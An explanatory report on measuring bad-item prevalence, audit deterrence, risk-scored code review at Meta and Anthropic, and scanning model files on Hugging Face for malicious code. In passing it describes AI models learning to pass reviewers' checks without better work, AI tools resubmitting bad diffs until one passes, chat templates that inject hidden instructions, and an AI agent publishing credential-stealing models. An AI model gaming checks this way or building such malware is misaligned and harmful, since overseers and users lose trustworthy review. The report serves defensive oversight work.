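| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 100 | 100 |
| Bad models | 10 | 1 |
| Uses per month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
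| Uses of bad models | 10 | 4,000 |
| Prevalence by item | 10% | 1% |
| Prevalence by use | 0.1% | 40% |

Firm B has fewer bad models than firm A but a far worse problem. If its reviewers checked 20 models at random, they would miss the bad one 80% of the time. If they instead checked the models behind 20 random entries in the log of model uses, they would almost certainly find it. At firm A, checking 20 log entries would find a bad model only 2% of the time, while checking 20 random models would find one about 90% of the time. Firm A's ten bad models do little harm at present, but somebody may start using them next month.

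Meta's *Prevalence* page defines prevalence as the estimated percentage of views on Facebook or Instagram that were of violating content. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content accounted for 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025. YouTube publishes a similar measure, the violative view rate, based on a sample of videos people have watched. This measure excludes spam, so a low rate doesn't show that viewers see little spam.

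Weighting by use doesn't solve the problem of rare harms. Meta finds too few examples of the rarest violations in its samples to estimate their prevalence, so it publishes only an upper limit. The five malicious repositories on Hugging Face had 2,428 downloads in total, while all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and the Qwen models alone had about 3.5 billion in seven months. A sample of 10,000 downloads would have had less than a 0.7% chance of including any of the five, even lower than the chance with a sample of repositories.

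The measure also assumes that harm is proportional to use. Meta openly makes this assumption for posts, but for fake accounts it estimates the share of active accounts that are fake, whether or not anybody sees them. An organisation has to make the same choice for its artifacts. A model that gives slightly wrong answers does harm each time someone uses it, so it makes sense to count its uses, but a security hole in rarely used code may do all its harm on the one day an attacker finds it.

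### Drawing more of the bad items without bias

Random sampling finds few of the bad items, and triage gives no valid estimate of prevalence. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, combines the two approaches. Its system, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), gives each item a chance of selection that rises with its number of views and with a risk score from a machine-learning model. To estimate prevalence, the system divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to be picked counts for a tenth as much.

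The same idea works for code. Suppose a risk score marks 1,000 of the month's 10,000 diffs as high-risk, and reviewers read 250 of those and 250 of the other 9,000. They find 50 bad diffs in the first group and two in the second. Each high-risk diff they read represents 4 diffs and each low-risk one represents 36, so the estimate is 200 + 72 = 272 bad diffs, or 2.7%. The reviewers found 52 bad diffs in the 500 they read, but would have found only about 14 in a uniform sample of the same size.

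The method works only if every item has some chance of being selected. If the reviewers read only high-risk diffs, they have no way to estimate the 72 bad ones in the low-risk group. The estimate also depends heavily on a few finds. One more bad diff in the low-risk sample would have added 36 to the total. Dobi and colleagues warn that at Pinterest, too, a few heavily weighted items can shift the day's figure.

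Adding risk scores to sampling by views raised the share of violating items in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6.0 to 11.4, depending on the policy. The company keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't judge how rare these violations are. In three typical setups, Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, which lets it reliably detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next. People could not label that many items, so a large language model does it, at about 5% of the cost of human labels.

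Pinterest's measured prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason to distrust complaints and reverts as measures of quality.

### When reviewers mislabel the sample

Every estimate so far assumes that reviewers judge each item correctly, but their mistakes can matter more than sample size. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better training and procedures for the people who label the samples. YouTube states that its 95% intervals do not account for reviewer errors, so the true uncertainty is larger than published.

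An overseer who knows how often the reviewers err can correct the estimate with a standard formula. With a detection rate r and a false alarm rate a, the true prevalence is (measured prevalence − a)/(r − a). Suppose reviewers catch 80% of bad items, wrongly flag 3% of good ones, and call 5% of a sample bad. The true prevalence is then 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6%, roughly half of what they measured.

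The correction is unreliable when faults are rare. With the same reviewers and a true prevalence of 0.1%, the measured figure would be about 3.1%, nearly all of it false alarms. The overseer would have to know the false alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point to recover the true figure. Having a second reviewer examine every flagged item is more practical, and it takes little time because few items are flagged.

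Dobi and colleagues estimate the error rates by having policy specialists label a reference set and sending a random sample of each day's items to human reviewers. They found that for many policies, inconsistent labelling and shifts in the mix of content caused more of the daily variation than sampling error did. A larger sample would not have reduced the variation from those causes. Nor would it fix the problem in code review if two reviewers often disagree about whether a diff is bad.

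### Audits as a deterrent

Sampling can also reduce harm through deterrence, if people behave better because someone may inspect their work. Game theorists model this as an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect. Let G be the gain from breaking the rule unnoticed, P the penalty for getting caught, and s the chance of getting caught. Breaking the rule is worth (1 − s)G − sP on average, which is negative once s exceeds G/(G + P). If the penalty is nine times the gain, any chance of getting caught above 10% is enough. If inspectors recognise only half of the violations they look at, they would have to inspect more than 20% of the work.

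When everybody obeys the rule, inspections find nothing and seem like a waste, so the inspector has a reason to stop, but breaking the rule then becomes worthwhile again. In the simplest game-theory model, where neither side can commit in advance, the violation rate settles at the level where the expected benefit of an inspection equals the effort it takes. If an inspection takes one hour and catching a violation saves 20, that rate is 5%. A harsher penalty would not lower it, because the inspector would respond by inspecting less. An organisation can avoid this result by announcing an inspection rate and keeping to it even after a long run of inspections that find nothing.

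The best-known field evidence comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with government money. Normally, the government audited about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, officials in randomly chosen areas learned that their project was certain to be audited. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour had cost, and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. The share of road spending that was missing was 27.7% in villages without the announcement and 19.2% in villages that expected an audit.

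The estimated difference of 8.5 percentage points is somewhat uncertain and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a wider measure that includes works such as drains and retaining walls shows a clear effect of about nine points. The effect seems to come from the threat of an audit rather than the auditors' visits, because Olken found no significant difference between villages audited during construction and those audited only after the engineers had taken their measurements.

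Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but the problems were mostly missing paperwork, which would not prove theft in court. Penalties mattered too, as the estimated missing share under audit was only 6% in villages whose head faced re-election within two years. Olken (2005), in an earlier version of *Monitoring Corruption*, judged the audits highly cost-effective.

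Some officials apparently switched to favouritism in hiring, which the auditors didn't examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Other people may also watch less closely when they know an auditor is coming. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, built on the same experiment and found that inviting villagers to monitor the project substantially reduced missing money, but only where there was no audit. A company that adds random audits to its code review should check whether colleagues begin to read less carefully.

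Olken compared an audit rate of 4% with one of 100%, so the experiment doesn't show what a rate of 10% or 20% would have achieved. Such rates would probably still deter some poor work by a company's own engineers, who are identifiable, answer to managers, have reputations to protect, and can take more care over an AI-written diff before submitting it. Audits will reduce careless mistakes less than deliberate shortcuts.

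Anonymous uploaders have much less to lose. YouTube bars a channel from posting for a week after one strike and terminates it after three strikes within 90 days. That is a serious threat to someone who has spent years building an audience, but not to someone who can open a new account in a few minutes. The people behind the fake privacy filter appear to have already had nearly the same code on a second account. In the inspection game, P is close to zero for such uploaders, so G/(G + P) is close to 1. Only near-certain detection would deter them, and sampling can't provide that. A hub could raise P by verifying identities or requiring a deposit, but this would also burden honest uploaders.

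An AI system has no salary or reputation to protect, and finding a bad diff does not by itself change the model that wrote it. But the companies around the system can respond to a penalty. A firm can drop a coding tool that keeps failing audits, which gives the vendor a reason to improve the next version. Telling a model that its work may be audited might also affect what it produces, but an experiment on village officials is no evidence for that, so an organisation would have to test it on the model it uses.

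Developers can also train a model on audit results. This can reduce the faults that reviewers catch, but the model may learn to pass their checks without getting better at the work, much as the Indonesian officials shifted to hiring relatives. If developers keep some checks out of training, reviewers can use them later to tell whether the work has improved.

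## Ranking code changes by risk before they are merged

Reviewing a random sample of diffs shows how common bad ones are but stops few of them. A risk score can direct reviewers to the diffs most likely to do harm and identify those that seem safe enough to merge without human review. Meta uses its score in both ways. Its RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Adams and colleagues described in May 2026, handles up to 25,000 diffs a day. It merges those that pass a series of checks and leaves the rest to human reviewers.

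### A diff's route through RADAR

Suppose RACER, Meta's tool for routine code chores, writes a diff that deletes an unused function. RACER works from runbooks, which are prompts that engineers have prepared for particular chores. RADAR first classifies the diff by its author, because different authors have to meet different conditions. Authors include people, RACER and codemods, which are programs that make one kind of edit across the whole codebase.

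| Source of the diff | Risk score must be among | Does a language model read each diff? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | No limit | No | Engineers approve the codemod itself |
| Codemod that uses a language model | The lowest 20% | Yes | Engineers approve its configuration |
| RACER runbook with a strong record | The lowest 50% | Yes | 60-day record, daily cap, blocklist |
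| Other RACER runbook | The lowest 20% | Yes | 60-day record, daily cap, blocklist |
| Person | The lowest 5% | Yes | Suitable role and experience |

A codemod with fixed rules makes predictable edits, so engineers can review the codemod once and merge thousands of its diffs without reviewing each one. They can't do this for a language model, which may write something different each time.

The diff in this example comes from a runbook, so RADAR checks the runbook's record over the past 60 days. The runbook must have landed a minimum number of diffs, had few reverted or rejected, and caused no production incidents. A blocklist permanently bars runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also excludes runbooks with certain words, such as "test", in their names, so that none alters the testing system without human oversight. Each runbook also has a daily cap, which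 ranges from 10 diffs to 2,000 for high-volume runbooks with established safety records. If a trusted runbook starts to produce bad diffs, the cap limits how many can land before somebody notices.

Sixty days without an incident is weak evidence that a runbook is safe, because incidents are rare anyway. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that in one part of Meta, 305 of 181,052 diffs, or about one in 600, caused a severe fault in the summer of 2023. A runbook that lands ten diffs a day lands 600 in 60 days. If those diffs were as risky as that average, the runbook would have a 36% chance of causing no incidents. Ruling out the average rate with 95% confidence would take about 1,800 diffs without an incident. Adams and colleagues do not disclose the minimum number that Meta requires.

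If the runbook qualifies, RADAR applies fixed rules that exclude diffs touching open-source code or code subject to US financial-reporting law, and diffs that need additional reviews for other reasons. Then it compares the diff's score with the threshold. Meta writes thresholds as percentiles, so P20 admits only the 20% of diffs with the lowest scores, and a lower percentile is stricter. Each organisation can choose its own thresholds. One has set its threshold for automated diffs so loosely that the score excludes almost none of them, which leaves the decision to the next stage.

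At that stage a language model reads the code and sorts the changes in a diff into categories. Deleting unused code, adding tests and correcting comments count as safe, while large structural changes, apparent bugs and possible security holes count as risky. The diff passes only if every change is in a safe category and the model rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. A rating of 8 doesn't mean the model has an 80% probability of being right, and Adams and colleagues give no detection rate for the model.

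The diff must also pass automatic validation, such as builds and tests. If it passes, RADAR lands it after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A diff that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer.

The author of a human-written diff must have a suitable job or have committed more than ten diffs in the past year, and must belong to a team that responds to emergencies. If the diff passes, its author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR skips this later review if the diff also meets stricter criteria.

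### How to read a risk score

Meta developed the Diff Risk Score for code freezes, the periods around events such as Black Friday when it used to stop most changes to its products. The score let it accept the safer code changes, or diffs, during these periods. During one event in 2024, engineers merged more than 10,000 diffs that a freeze would have blocked, with minimal production impact, according to Meta (2025). By 2025 the company had 19 uses for its risk tools.

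The early score came from a formula that combined about a dozen facts, such as how many files a diff changed, how many diffs its author had landed before, and whether an earlier change to the same file had caused an incident. The formula took no account of what the code did, so a diff that only added a comment could get a high score because it touched a file that had been involved in an earlier incident.

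Abreu and colleagues therefore labelled each past diff 1 if it had caused a severe fault and 0 if it had not, and trained language models to produce the label from the diff's title, test plan and code. The score for a new diff is the probability that the model assigns to a 1.

The model's raw scores are likely to be far too high as probabilities of an incident, though they can still put diffs in a useful order. Abreu and colleagues trained the model on one harmful diff for every five harmless ones, because it might otherwise have learned to output 0 every time. In reality, only about one diff in 600 was harmful.

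To judge a risk ranking, an overseer needs two figures from a test on past diffs: the share of diffs that the risk score flags (g) and the share of incidents that those diffs caused (y). A flagged diff is y/g times as risky as an average diff, and an unflagged one is (1 − y)/(1 − g) times as risky.

To illustrate the score's goal, Adams and colleagues describe flagging 10% of diffs and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Flagged diffs would then be 6 times as risky as average (0.60/0.10), and the others about 0.44 times as risky (0.40/0.90). But 40% of incidents would still come from unflagged diffs, because there are nine times as many of them. If 300 of a month's 10,000 diffs were bad and the score caught the same share of them, the 1,000 flagged diffs would include 180 bad ones and the other 9,000 would include 120.

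The published test results are less impressive than that example. The table below compares it with the old formula and with the best language model in the 2024 tests.

| Score | Diffs flagged | Incidents caught | Risk of a flagged diff (average = 1) | Risk of an unflagged diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example from 2026 | 10% | 60% | 6.0 | 0.44 |
| Old formula | 10% | 27.9% | 2.8 | 0.80 |
| Language model, 2024 | 5% | 26.2% | 5.2 | 0.78 |
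| Language model, 2024 | 10% | 42.3% | 4.2 | 0.64 |
| Language model, 2024 | 50% | 88.5% | 1.8 | 0.23 |

Even a diff with five times the average risk is probably harmless. The 5% of diffs that the 2024 model flagged as riskiest, about 9,050, included 80 of the 305 that caused severe faults. Reviewers would have had to read 113 flagged diffs for each harmful one, and that many false alarms may lead people to stop taking the flags seriously. In the safer half, about one diff in 2,600 caused a severe fault.

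A percentile threshold also fixes the share of diffs that pass, not the risk that a company accepts. If a new coding tool made every diff twice as risky, their ranking would not change. If the company calculated its percentiles from current diffs, half would still pass at P50, but they would cause twice as many incidents.

A flag's usefulness depends heavily on how common incidents are. At Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, about 5% of code changes lead to an incident serious enough for a formal report, roughly 30 times the rate in Meta's data. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model that caught 78.8% of the risky changes at Prime Video, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. With the same detection and false alarm rates, only about 29% of flagged changes would be risky if incidents were as rare as at Meta.

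These results come from 149 risky past changes and 2,831 others, and Prime Video had not yet tried the model alongside live deployments. The size of a change was a poor indicator of its risk, so a company without a trained model may miss risky changes if it sends only its longest diffs to human reviewers.

### Safer diffs or safer review

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs by the time of the paper and landed 331,720 of them. The diffs it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other diffs and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

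These figures do not show that automated review is safer than human review. RADAR accepts only diffs that are unlikely to cause trouble, so those diffs would have a lower incident rate even if its reviewer added nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign diffs to RADAR at random.

The 2024 tests give a rough idea of how much selection alone could affect incident rates. The half of diffs with the lowest scores caused 11.5% of the severe faults, and the other half caused 88.5%. Splitting diffs at P50 would thus produce one group with about an eighth of the other's incident rate, even if both were reviewed the same way. RADAR's eligibility rules narrow the selection further by excluding sensitive code and any runbook with an incident in the past 60 days. Selection could plausibly account for the whole factor of 50, but the published data don't show whether it does.

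The revert rate also suggests that RADAR's diffs are mostly the kind that cannot take a product down. Reverts fell only to a third, but they should have become much rarer if RADAR's checks caught far more mistakes than human reviewers do. When a runbook deletes a function that somebody still needs, an engineer restores it, and customers may never notice.

Both rates are also per diff reviewed, and RADAR did not land 203,570 of the diffs it reviewed. A diff that never lands can't cause an incident or need a revert. If all the reverts were among the diffs that RADAR landed, dividing by the number landed would raise the revert rate from a third of the comparison rate to just over half, and the incident rate from a fiftieth of the comparison rate to about 1/31.

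The absolute number of incidents matters more than either ratio to someone deciding whether to allow automatic landing, but Meta doesn't publish it. If other diffs caused incidents at the 2023 rate, one fiftieth of that rate would mean about 18 incidents among RADAR's 535,290 diffs. Many companies would accept that to save reviewers' time. The paper adds that experts examined every incident and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that a reviewer would not have caught them. This judgement was made in hindsight, but it is more relevant than the ratios because it concerns the same diffs.

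Meta also relaxed RADAR's threshold from P25 to P50, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this raised the share of diffs approved without making the product less safe. They compared results before and after the change, and note that other rules and models may have changed at the same time. They give the approval rate after the change, 60.31%, but not the rate before it. The safety figures cover all 535,290 diffs, including those that RADAR reviewed under the old threshold. If the diffs between P25 and P50 caused more incidents, the increase might not show in the average, so those diffs need separate figures.

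The paper's claim about speed can't be taken literally either. It reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 3.3 or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of 70% or 77%. The time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower. Some of both differences must come from the diffs themselves, because simple diffs are quicker to review whoever reviews them.

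### Dividing other work by risk

The Anthropic team that develops Claude Code, an AI coding tool, also uses a risk score to determine how many people read a change. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), AI agents look for bugs in every pull request, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. A classifier then determines whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one human, who can be the author, as long as reverts and incidents do not increase.

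Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20%.

Other companies can now buy this kind of automation. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic launched a beta version of Claude Ship, a suite of agents that review code, fix pull requests and approve them according to set policies. A buyer may not have the hundreds of traced incidents that Meta used to test its score.

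Triage also works for documents. In *SAGE*, Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) present a system of the same name that turns clients' guidelines for data-labelling projects into working documents, such as instructions for labellers. It first extracts individual rules from the guidelines, then writes documents from the approved ones. Of 812 documents, it approved 54.2% automatically, sent 42.8% to people and rejected 3.0%.

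SAGE scores each document out of 5 on four qualities, including how many of the rules it covers and whether its sections contradict each other, and combines the scores into a weighted average. A document passes with 4.0 or more and goes to a person with a score from 3.5 up to 4.0. The system has to rewrite anything lower. The share that goes to people depends on where SAGE's owners set these limits, so sending 42.8% to reviewers is evidence of care only if the documents they don't see are good.

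SAGE judges rules by their lowest score instead of their average, so a high score on one measure can't offset a low score on another. A rule needs at least 4 out of 5 on every measure to pass without human review. A document with one score of 3 can still pass if its other scores are high enough, even though annotators work from the document.

Sedigin and colleagues asked experts to label 300 rules without seeing the automatic verdicts, a check that Adams and colleagues do not report for RADAR. The experts agreed with 94.1% of the language model's approvals, and the model approved 97.4% of the rules that the experts considered good. Together with the overall agreement of 93.3%, these figures imply that the experts considered about 70 rules faulty and that the model approved roughly 14 of them. The model therefore caught about 80% of the faulty rules, a much weaker result than the headline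 figures suggest.

There was no comparable test for the 812 documents. One expert inspected the output from 10 to 15 source documents and found the scores consistent with human judgement. The developers also chose SAGE's limits using the same 120 source documents they tested it on, so it may do worse on new ones.

### How triage goes wrong

A risk score trained on past failures can miss harm that nobody recorded as a failure. Meta's labels mark diffs that someone identified as the cause of a severe fault. Like revert counts, they leave out security holes that no attacker has exploited yet.

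The history also reflects the effect of past reviews. Suppose programmers often made a certain mistake when they changed login code, but reviewers always caught it. Those diffs would have caused no incidents, so a model trained on the record would give changes to login code a low risk score. If the company then removed the reviewers because of that score, the mistakes would start to reach customers. A test on past diffs wouldn't reveal this problem, since people reviewed those diffs too.

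Abreu and colleagues warn that their risk models may also degrade over time and need periodic retraining. They trained the models on diffs from January 2022 to May 2023 and tested them on diffs from July to early October 2023. Their best model worked almost as well in a second organisation at Meta, where flagging 10% of diffs caught 39.4% of incidents. But that organisation shared the same tools and review practices, so a new generation of AI coding tools would be a harder test.

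If Meta replaces the model that RACER runs on, a runbook's 60-day record describes the old model's work. Restarting the 60 days after each model change would be safer, though it would send more diffs to people for a while.

Programmers can learn what lowers the risk score. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Meta of 15,794 code changes, or diffs, from the riskiest 5%. For about half of them, Meta automatically assigned an extra reviewer and warned programmers who tried to merge the diff without dealing with the risk. Programmers could override the warning if they gave a reason.

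Authors in that group abandoned 13% more diffs than the control group, and 9.6% more diffs ended up below the high-risk threshold. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments, while the time from publication to landing rose by only 0.45%. Because Meta assigned the diffs at random, these differences are good evidence that the warning and extra reviewer changed how people worked.

It is less certain that the code became safer. Authors often reworked a flagged diff until its score fell below the threshold, which spared them the extra review. Paraspatki and colleagues caution that the lower score is a model's output, not an observed reduction in incidents. An author might fix a real danger, or might split one large change into small diffs that each score lower. Splitting the change would improve the figures but leave the same code in the product.

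AI tools can unintentionally get a bad diff past a check because they can easily revise and resubmit it. If a check wrongly passes 10% of bad diffs and a tool submits five bad versions, at least one will pass 41% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. A company can guard against this by counting failed attempts and sending the diff to a person after the second or third.

A reviewer that resembles the author may overlook the same mistakes. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code and also does the automated review. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the software developer paddo (2026) counted 51 occasions in personal logs when a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug on 29 of them. This is one developer's record, not a random sample, and another pass by Claude might have found some of the same bugs, but it is still a good reason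 to try a different model as the reviewer. SAGE does this by having Claude write the documents and a Qwen model score them.

Finally, triage removes information needed to judge whether it works. When RADAR lands a diff that nobody has read, Meta doesn't learn whether a reader would have objected. One condition for a runbook is that people reject few of its diffs, but once the diffs land automatically, the rejection rate will be low simply because few people look at them. Conversely, if an author fixes a dangerous diff because of its high risk score, the diff causes no incident, and a model retrained on that outcome would treat the score as a false alarm.

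SAGE has a similar weakness. It adjusts its automatic judge using the approvals that reviewers give without edits. If tired reviewers approve documents without reading them, the judge will become more lenient, and even fewer bad documents will reach a person.

### Reading a random share of what passed

People can fix most of these problems by reviewing a random sample of the diffs the system has approved. After the system has made its decision, a program can select one in a hundred approved diffs and hold it until a person has read it. The diff should arrive in the reviewer's ordinary queue with no sign that it has passed, because people tend to read less carefully when they believe a machine has already done the work.

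Suppose a company's system approves 9,000 diffs a month and reviewers read a random 100. If they would have blocked two, the estimate is 2%, or about 180 bad diffs merged unread each month. By the sampling formulas for small counts, the true share could be as high as 6%. The estimate is rough, but a sample this size can reveal a serious failure of the risk score within a month. It also supplies labels for low-risk diffs, which the company can use to retrain the model. If both bad diffs came from the same runbook, the company can suspend that runbook and examine its other diffs.

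The company can't measure the incident rate by reading a sample of a hundred approved diffs, because incidents are too rare to turn up in so few and a reader might not recognise one anyway. It can instead count incidents across all the approved diffs, but the count alone doesn't show whether human review would have prevented any of them.

To find out, the company would have to send a random group of eligible diffs through ordinary human review and compare their incident rate with that of the diffs that landed automatically. Random selection would remove the selection problem in RADAR's figures. Because incidents are rare, the group would have to be large. If human review halved the rate from one in 1,300 to one in 2,600, the company would need more than 30,000 diffs in the human group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reverts are more common, so comparing revert rates would take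 a much smaller group.

A company can also use random readings before it relaxes a threshold. Before a move from P25 to P50, for example, reviewers still read the diffs between those points, so the company can run the automated checks on them without merging any based on the results, and see how many of the passing diffs the reviewers reject.

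## Checking models at upload and when they are loaded

The diffs Meta scores come from its own staff and tools, but a model on a public hub may come from a stranger, and loading it can run that stranger's code. The hub can look for such code when the files are uploaded. The user can look for it just before loading the model, or limit what the code can do.

### Why loading a model can run code

A trained model is mostly numbers, called weights. The developer saves them in a file, and the user's software rebuilds the model from it. Many developers save their models with pickle, a method built into the Python programming language. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that some of these instructions import functions and others call them. They normally assemble the model, but a malicious file can use them to run commands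 with the same access as the user's own programs.

SafeTensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids this by storing only the weights, but it has not replaced pickle. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the repositories on Hugging Face with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle file. Repositories that offered their models only as pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month.

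A repository can also contain Python scripts that run when someone loads the model. New model designs often have parts that standard software doesn't support, so the developer supplies the code for them. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, counted 36,697 repositories with such code on Hugging Face, or 1.74% of the total. The scripts run only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. Siddiq and colleagues also read roughly 600 online discussions of this setting and its equivalent on another hub. Many users wrongly believed that the setting only let their software read the model's description.

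Even a format without such instructions can carry something harmful. GGUF files usually include a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. The template normally can't take control of the computer, but Düzgün found malicious ones that added instructions the user never saw. Models in SafeTensors format come with templates too, in a separate file, so choosing a safe format for the weights doesn't make the rest of the repository safe.

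### What the hub checks and what it leaves to users

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the company scans files each time someone uploads a change. One scan uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and Cisco has agreed to provide an updated version for every public file. Another scan lists the functions a pickle file imports and highlights the suspicious ones. Hugging Face also shows results from outside security companies. In October 2025, it added results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs (VirusTotal, 2025).

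Of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied, only Hugging Face had documented automatic scans. OpenMMLab, which had just 16 repositories, relied on its maintainers to review every contribution. None of the five isolated a model's own loading code from the rest of the user's computer.

When a scan on Hugging Face finds an unsafe file, the site shows a warning and advises the owner to remove the file. It marks clean files with a badge. A missing badge may mean that the scan is unfinished or has failed. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, according to the hub's documentation, the virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and many language models come in larger files. Hugging Face describes its pickle scan as "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final safety check to the user.

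The user then has to decide what a warning means, and most warnings are false alarms. JFrog (2025) analysed the models that Hugging Face marked as unsafe because of pickle scanning, and concluded that more than 96% of them were harmless. JFrog was launching a rival scanner at the time, so it had a reason to stress this. But Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, found an even higher share of false alarms. They ran several static scanners, which examine files without running them, on 10,000 models. The scanners flagged 565 models between them, and only eight of those were malicious.

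The scanners' combined false alarm rate was only 5.6%, but malicious models are so rare that false alarms can still outnumber real detections. Many scanners check for a list of functions that attackers use, but honest developers use some of them too. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says that code inside a model's weights isn't always malicious.

JFrog warns that users learn to ignore such labels. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) looked at what happened to 16,977 models that one security company had flagged. It found that 22.1% of these models were mentioned in the code of at least one open-source project, and that more than 5,000 repositories mentioned at least one of them. The code patterns extracted for the study showed no sign that developers verified where a model came from.

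The study shows that a warning won't reliably keep a model out of use, so an organisation that wants to keep flagged models out has to block them. It doesn't show that thousands of projects run malicious code, because many of the flags may have been false alarms. Some developers may also have adopted a model before anyone flagged it.

The hub's scanners also focus more on saved models than on loading scripts. Siddiq and colleagues ran four such scanners on the repositories they had collected, and the scanners flagged nothing in the code that runs at loading, possibly because it was harmless. However, ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from 24 November in which an AI agent published models whose scripts stole passwords and other credentials, and one of the models drew no warning. JFrog, which discovered the campaign, found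 no sign of a real victim, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day.

Loading scripts are ordinary code, so a firm can have a programmer read them before first use, as in a code review. The programmer should treat them as code from a stranger, whatever the hub's reputation.

### Limiting what a file can do

The strictest loading rule is to accept only formats that hold nothing but data. SafeTensors suits this rule because its loader rejects any file that contains more than the weights it declares. The firm has to apply the rule to every file it loads, not to whole model families. Kellas and colleagues found that developers often keep an old pickle file next to the SafeTensors version. People who adapt a model for a new task also tend to add their own pickle files, for instance to record training settings.

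If a model exists only as a pickle file, the firm can use a loader that permits only listed functions and refuses everything else. The list can be short. Some scanners look for forbidden functions instead, but Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) points out that a complete list of those would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice.

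PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, now uses such a loader by default, but its list is too short for many genuine models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one model that the loader would refuse. Developers may turn off a check that blocks too many genuine models. The developers of flair, a language-analysis library, did so, which left anyone who loaded a flair model exposed.

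PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list for each library. It reads the library's source code to find which types of object its models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. The loader then permits only those. Making a list takes a median of 14 seconds and has to be repeated only when the library changes. PickleBall typically adds less than a millisecond to each load.

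Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones. It blocked every malicious model but failed to load 51 (20%) of the harmless ones. PyTorch's loader also blocked all 84 malicious models, and it blocked 95 of the harmless ones.

The 20% failure rate is a poor forecast for any particular firm, because 44 of the 51 failures involved two versions of YOLO, a tool for recognising objects in images. Those models used inconsistent names for the same components. Every model loaded for 11 of the 16 libraries tested. A firm can easily check in advance whether PickleBall works with the libraries it uses.

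Despite the perfect score against malicious models, an attacker might be able to do damage by combining permitted functions, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack. A permitted-function loader also controls only the pickle file, so it does not protect against attacks through loading scripts or chat templates.

### Watching what a model does

The least strict option is to let the model run unrestricted on an isolated computer and watch what it does. Ali and Case built ModelShield to do this.

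To open a file, start another program or connect to the internet, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system. Loading one model can produce thousands of system calls, mostly from the surrounding software, so a plain log doesn't show which ones the model caused. Ali and Case describe an earlier system with this weakness, and 84% of the models it flagged were false alarms.

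ModelShield traces each system call back to its cause. It wraps the standard functions for loading and running models, so that each use labels the current task. A monitor inside the operating system reads the label every time that task makes a system call. If the task starts another task or program, the monitor copies the label to it. ModelShield can therefore connect a command with the model that triggered it, even when several programs ran in between.

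ModelShield then compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. In one pattern, a program reads a file of login keys, connects to an outside computer and sends data to it. ModelShield also feeds the loaded model some made-up input, because malicious code may not run until someone uses the model. In their main scan, Ali and Case found 19 models whose malicious code ran only at that stage.

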